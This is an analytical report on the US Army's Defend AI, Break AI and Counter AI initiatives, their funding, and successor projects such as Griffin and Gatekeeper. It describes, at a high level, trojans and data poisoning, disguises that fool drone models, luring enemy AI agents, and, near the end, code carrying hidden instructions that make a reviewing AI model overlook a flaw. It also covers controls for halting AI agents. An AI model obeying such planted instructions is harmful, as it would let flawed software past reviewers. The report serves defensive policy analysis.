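Swanson gave Counter AI two aims in August 2024. The first was to keep the Army's platforms, algorithms and capabilities secure from attack. The second, according to Federal News Network, was "how we counter what the adversary has". Breaking Defense quoted only the first aim and called Counter AI "more of a defensive initiative".

The two aims require different work. To protect its own drone from deceptive patterns, the Army can retrain the model, add a second sensor or ask an operator to confirm targets. It cannot do these things to an enemy drone, so it would have to disguise its vehicles, interfere with the enemy's sensors or shoot the drone down, probably without ever having examined the model on board.

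The same research can nonetheless help with both. A disguise that fools an American drone in a red-team exercise may also fool a foreign one, especially if the two drones' models were trained on similar images. DARPA told prospective SABER contractors that ways of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones were "certainly within scope".

### The boundary with Defend AI

Swanson acknowledged that Counter AI and Defend AI were similar. According to Breaking Defense, she said Counter AI focused on adversaries, while Defend AI dealt with problems that may occur naturally in a model from an outside supplier. She expected some lessons from Defend AI to apply to Counter AI.

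This does not fit the officials' other descriptions of Defend AI, which cover deliberate attacks and not only natural faults. Volkwine reported that Bang had named poisoned data, adversarial attacks and trojans among the risks that prompted it. According to Breaking Defense, the July 2024 request for comments on the layered framework also covered data poisoning and model theft.

Three cases show how the initiatives differ. A supplier's model that performs badly in cloudy conditions is a problem only for Defend AI. Counter AI alone deals with an enemy drone that recognises American vehicles, since vetting the Army's own models would not affect it. A trojan that a foreign intelligence service plants in a supplier's training data concerns both Defend AI and Counter AI, because it is a hostile attack and also a risk of buying from outside.

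Separating the initiatives by the decision each supports would be clearer than separating them by whether someone caused the problem on purpose. Defend AI helps the Army decide whether to adopt a model and what safeguards to add. Counter AI helps it decide what to do about an opponent, including after a model is in use. Some overlap would remain, with the danger that each team assumes the other is looking for trojans, but it need not do much harm while one office runs both.

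### "Counter-counter AI" and secrecy

In October 2024 Bang said the Army was also thinking ahead to "counter-counter AI". MeriTalk's report does not define the term, but a likely parallel is electronic warfare, where one side uses radar, the other jams it, and the first changes its radar to work despite the jamming. Counter-counter AI would then mean keeping the Army's AI working after an enemy finds a way to defeat it.

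Bang described the benefit as time, asking how to give soldiers "five seconds, a minute, 10 minutes" and whether they could count on it. He seems to have accepted that any advantage would be temporary. If a new disguise confuses enemy drones for a minute, a vehicle could cross open ground, but the crew has to know they have a minute rather than ten seconds. This is hard to test, especially against an enemy model that the Army does not have and that its owners may retrain at any time.

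Officials did not plan to discuss much of this work in public. Swanson said the Army would share some findings at conferences but withhold others, because it did not want to tell adversaries exactly how it planned to counter them. This caution makes sense because an enemy that learns which disguise defeats its drones can collect pictures of the disguise and retrain the model.

Because the Army keeps its methods secret, outsiders cannot judge whether they work, or even whether the second aim of Counter AI ever became a funded program. They would expect the same silence from a successful secret effort as from one that stopped after the announcement. The Army could still say how many of its models a red team had attacked, and how many it had fixed or withdrawn as a result, without telling an enemy how to defeat any of them.

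## Contracts, prizes and progress since 2024

The Army paid for work on secure and reliable AI before and after it announced Defend AI, Break AI and Counter AI, but it rarely linked a payment to any of them by name. Much of the money came through xTech and Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), two programs for small companies that ASA(ALT) also runs. xTech holds prize competitions and often lets the winners bid for SBIR research contracts. A company can win a prize without getting a contract, so the contract values that the Army advertises with each competition are only the most it might spend.

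### Where the money went

| Date | Vehicle | Recipient | Sum | Purpose | Link to an initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Two contracts | Booz Allen Hamilton, Red Hat | At most $2 million together | AI-vetting tools | For Linchpin; earlier than the AI plan |
| By June 2024 | Two SBIR contracts | Latent AI, Enveil | Almost $4 million together | Pipeline tools and services | For Linchpin |
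| July 2024 | Prizes (xTechScalable AI) | Winners from eight finalists | Up to $370,000 | Defences against attacks on AI | Similar aims to Defend AI and Counter AI |
| July–August 2024 | Invitation to bid (SBIR topic A244-P006) | Winners of xTechScalable AI only | Up to $2 million each, $8 million in all | Defences against attacks on AI | Similar aims to Defend AI and Counter AI |
| October 2024 | Prizes and invitation to bid (xTechScalable AI 2) | 16 teams, with Protopia AI first | Up to $603,000 in prizes | Risk management, testing, battlefield analysis | Same plan as Defend AI |
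| September 2025 | Prizes (xTech AI Grand Challenge) | Six winners | $1.1 million | Preparing data for AI | Supported the AI plan |
| January 2026 (announced) | SBIR contract | Striveworks | Undisclosed | Testing AI models | Same task as Break AI |

Linchpin's program office awarded the 2023 contracts to Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, and Red Hat, a software company. According to Breaking Defense, the companies were to develop tools for "Traceability, Observability, Replaceability, and Consumability". Traceability presumably meant knowing where a model and its data came from, which later became one of Defend AI's main concerns. The budget was at most $2 million, which was small for this work.

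The contracts with Latent AI and Enveil came out of xTechPrime, a 2023 competition in which small companies worked with larger partners. *Accelerating the Army's AI Strategy* (Volkwine and Lusher, 2024) describes Enveil's product as privacy technology and Latent AI's as a platform for running models efficiently. Both could be useful to Linchpin, but neither seems to be a tool for finding trojans.

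The Army has also published larger figures that are easy to misread. In June 2024 Volkwine put SBIR's active AI projects at nearly $102 million, spread over about 75 small businesses, but that total covered all kinds of AI work. In October Volkwine and Lusher reported nearly $10 million for five companies whose work was "aligned to" Linchpin's needs, and an estimated $45 million in Linchpin contracts for fiscal 2025. Both writers were contractors who supported the office running these programs. It is unclear how much of the $45 million the Army later awarded.

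The two known contracts for SABER, DARPA's program for red teaming AI in the field, total $7.9 million, more than the four early Linchpin contracts combined.

### The Scalable AI competitions

In late 2023, several months before he announced the AI plan, Bang asked for a competition on attacks against AI. In the SBIR topic attached to this competition, xTechScalable AI, the Army said it knew of defences against particular attacks but wanted ones that would work against "universal AI threat vectors". It gave priority to five needs, including ways to test a model's defences and to check that nobody had tampered with its training data. Much of this reappeared in Defend AI and Break AI.

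The eight finalists' proposals were quite different. BlueRiSC proposed separate modules to prevent and detect attacks, while Infleqtion wanted to protect navigation systems by comparing several sources of data. dMetrics offered software that helps analysts extract information from large amounts of text, and its published summary did not mention attacks on AI.

Only the winners could bid for follow-on contracts. Each could ask for up to $2 million for 18 months of work, so the advertised $8 million would have paid for four contracts at the maximum price. Bids were due on 20 August 2024, the day before Bang and Swanson introduced Break AI and Counter AI. The Army did not guarantee a contract even to the bidders it selected. It told bidders to assume work would start about 90 days after they bid, so an 18-month contract would have ended around May 2026. It is unclear which companies, if any,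 signed a contract.

The U.S. Army (2024) set three topics for the next competition, xTechScalable AI 2: automated tools for managing AI risk, techniques for testing AI pipelines, and battlefield analysis. More than 200 companies applied, according to *xTech Scalable AI 2 Competition* (Comanse, 2024). The Army gave 16 teams $10,000 each, and Bang met every team online. Twelve teams went on to the final in October 2024. Protopia AI won the $100,000 first prize. Finalists could also propose an SBIR contract worth up to $250,000 for early work or $2 million for a more mature product.

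The competition was loosely connected to Defend AI. Volkwine described Defend AI, Linchpin and the xTech competitions as parts of the same effort, and the topic on automated risk management fit Bang's hope of automating Defend AI's checks. But Comanse connected the competition only with Linchpin. Six of the 16 teams offered software for tasks such as displaying enemy positions or comparing courses of action, which does not make models more secure. Therefore, not all of the $603,000 should count as spending on Defend AI.

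Even the winning product, Protopia AI's software, addressed only part of Defend AI's goal. It lets a model work on data without exposing the raw information, which would help if the Army wanted to use a company's model on soldiers' records, but it would not show whether the model contained a trojan.

Trail of Bits, which had advised the Army on AI bills of materials (AI-BOMs) in 2023, reached the last 16 with ModelInspector, a tool that creates an AI-BOM for a system and searches it for weaknesses. Bang had stopped asking suppliers for AI-BOMs six months before the final, but the Army could avoid much of the argument about disclosure if it could draw up the lists itself. However, such a tool probably could not reconstruct the full history of a model's training data, which was one of the main reasons for wanting an AI-BOM.

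### The Striveworks testing contract

The clearest result of xTechScalable AI 2 is a contract for the Texas company Striveworks, which announced in January 2026 that the Army had selected it to test and evaluate AI models. Its competition entry, Valor, let users measure and rank models' performance on any dataset. Under the contract, the company will connect its evaluation service to Army systems, compare models in real time and look for hidden weaknesses by analysing metadata.

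Metadata here probably means details about each test image, such as the weather or location. If so, the Army could discover that a model with a good average score does badly in snow. That would help with one of the problems Break AI faced, though it would help less with trojans.

Striveworks did not disclose the contract's price, but the competition capped such contracts at $2 million. The announcement is the company's own account, and its description of itself as the Army's "provider of choice" is marketing. Striveworks made the announcement 15 months after the competition's final. If the plan's 500 days began on the day of the TechNet Augusta announcement, the plan ended in the same month that Striveworks announced the contract. The Army may have signed the contract earlier.

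Striveworks did not mention Break AI, even though it is doing the work that Bang described under that name. The Army's articles on the competitions do not report any award for Break AI or Counter AI. There may still have been one, because an SBIR contract carries the title of its topic and could support an initiative without naming it.

### New leaders and a reorganised Linchpin

Swanson had left the Army by April 2025, when GovCon Wire reported that she had joined a company's board. She and Bang had presented Defend AI less than a year earlier. Bang left in 2025 for the investment firm Carlyle and later became president of Two Six Technologies, a national security contractor, according to ExecutiveGov's *Former Deputy ASALT Young Bang Appointed President of Two Six Technologies*. Patel, who led the work on Linchpin, now works for Accenture Federal Services, according to Potomac Officers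 Club's *Bharat Patel*.

Brent Ingraham became head of ASA(ALT) on 22 September 2025, taking over more than 550 acquisition programs worth $170 billion. His background is mainly in vehicles and weapons, according to the U.S. Army's *Brent G. Ingraham sworn in as Assistant Secretary of the Army* (2025). He may well support the work on AI, but he could easily have overlooked three small initiatives with no known budget lines. It is unclear what happened to DASA(DES), Swanson's former office, which wrote the AI Layered Defense Framework.

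A U.S. Army (2024) briefing placed Linchpin in the planning phase of the Pentagon's software acquisition process. In October 2025, Brig. Gen. Kevin Chaney, the new head of its parent office, said Linchpin would "probably get rebranded" as AI and machine-learning tools. Minadeo (2025) reported that the Army would consolidate it under Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), its new system for sharing information and supporting commanders' decisions. Chaney added, "I don't see the Army walking away from that capability."

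Some evidence suggests that the move went ahead. By December 2025, Col. Chris Anderson, who had led the office that ran Linchpin, was project manager for data and AI in the Army's command-and-network organisation. In *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, Heininger (2025) quotes a senior official there who promised a pipeline to fill gaps in the Army's supply of models quickly. The pipeline sounds much like Linchpin, but neither the official nor Anderson used that name. It is unclear what Linchpin is now called, what its budget is, or whether it became a program of record by fiscal 2026, as Anderson had hoped.

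If Linchpin's work did move to NGC2, the three initiatives lost their planned customer, but NGC2 could become their customer instead. Like Linchpin, NGC2 needs to add new models quickly, and soldiers may adjust them in the field. Because a model could change between passing its tests at headquarters and entering combat, NGC2 may need repeatable testing even more than Linchpin did.

The AI Implementation Plan was still in official use in September 2025. Hepburn (2025), in *Army selects six winners in xTech AI Grand Challenge competition*, described the competition as supporting the plan and predicted that the winners would shape "AI risk management tools and frameworks". That resembles Defend AI's purpose, but the article does not mention that initiative. The winning products prepare data for AI, and Ozni AI won the top prize of $500,000. Automated data checks might catch some poisoning, although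 Hepburn presented them mainly as a way to save time and money and make models more accurate.

No closing report on the 500-day plan appears to be public.

### Later projects with similar aims

The Army has since started several AI projects that overlap with the 2024 initiatives. Most came from other offices, and similar aims alone do not make them successors.

**Project ARIA** (Army Rapid Implementation of Artificial Intelligence) began with an exercise that Army Secretary Dan Driscoll held with technology executives in September 2025. According to *Army leaders seeking new nominations for AI-enabled solutions through Project ARIA* (Song, 2026), Deputy Under Secretary of the Army David Fitzgerald leads the project, so it does not belong to ASA(ALT). Two of its three teams work on budgeting and supplies. The third is building a "model armory", from which soldiers will request AI for a particular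 need. Officials say in *Harnessing AI for the future* (U.S. Army, 2026) that the models are supposed to work even where an enemy blocks communications.

Like Linchpin, the armory delivers models to units. Vetting models was Defend AI's job, but officials have not explained how the Army will vet those in the armory. An armory makes vetting more important because a unit in the Pacific might receive a model trained for Europe, and its soldiers could not easily find out whether anyone had tested it for the new setting.

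A request from Picatinny Arsenal, New Jersey, comes closest to the goals of Defend AI and Break AI. In March 2026 the Army's Armaments Center there asked for research on detecting poisoned data and manipulated inputs, Keller reported. It also wanted ways to certify training data and to list a system's potential failures if it behaves unexpectedly. This closely resembles the question Bang asked about testing when he introduced Break AI.

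The center was asking for this 19 months after Break AI's announcement. That suggests the initiative had not produced a good answer, though parts of a large army often study the same problem separately. The request is also only an early step toward a finished tool. Companies have until March 2031 to send short papers, and the Army may then invite those with the more promising papers to submit full proposals.

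The April 2026 cyber exercise addressed part of Counter AI's second aim, which is to deal with an enemy's use of AI. Fourteen industry executives met Army leaders at the Pentagon to discuss a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an adversary used AI to attack Army networks faster than people could respond. Ingraham took part, but the office of Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, hosted it, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026).

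Axios reported that the participants also discussed how to lure and manipulate an enemy's AI agents. This would directly counter an adversary's AI, at least on computer networks. Lt. Gen. Eubank of Army Cyber Command left with 19 points to consider, none of them a specific product. After the exercise, he called the Army's efforts to defend its own AI "very nascent". That defence was Counter AI's other aim, which Swanson had announced 20 months earlier.

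**Project Griffin** is a pilot of some of these ideas. In August 2026 the Army asked companies for AI agents to defend its networks. It received over 100 submissions and chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for work worth $2.6 million in total (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). The request came from the Army's acquisition office for intelligence and spectrum warfare (Intelligence Community News, *Army seeks Project Griffin*). This is apparently the office that once ran Linchpin, under a new name.

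Griffin does part of Counter AI's job because it is meant to stop attackers who may be using AI. It would not help against an enemy drone that recognises American vehicles. The Army also wants to restrain the agents it buys. Lawrence reported that administrators must be able to set how confident an agent has to be before it acts, undo its commands, and stop its more serious pending actions within seconds. Defend AI had the same idea of stronger controls for more dangerous failures, but these agent controls protect a single system and do not give other programs a way to vet their models.

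**Project Gatekeeper**, which went live in October 2026, mainly checks ordinary software, though it resembles Defend AI in vetting products from outside companies. A company submits its code to an Army platform, which automatically tests it and can give it a "green check mark". Acting chief information officer Gabe Chiulli wants this to take minutes, whereas approval to operate on Army networks often takes months, according to Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*. Before the launch, GovCIO's *Army is Launching AI-Powered, Commercial-Facing DevSecOps Platform* reported that AI would give developers instant feedback and risk assessments.

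A clean result from Gatekeeper would be little evidence of how a model behaves, because a trojan usually lies in the model's parameters and the code that runs the model can still be sound. Gatekeeper does fit Bang's wish to automate security checks and make it easier for the Army to adopt commercial products. The Army could perhaps add tests of models to the same platform later.

Gatekeeper will use AI differently, to examine other companies' code. In November 2026 Chiulli said the Army would begin with OpenAI and expected to add AI models in the next quarter (Harper, 2026, *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper*). Other suppliers would probably follow. These third-party models would influence what enters Army networks, and a malicious company might hide instructions in its code to make a model overlook a flaw. Defend AI's framework was meant for this kind of risk, so Gatekeeper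 would be a good test of whether anyone in the Army still uses it.
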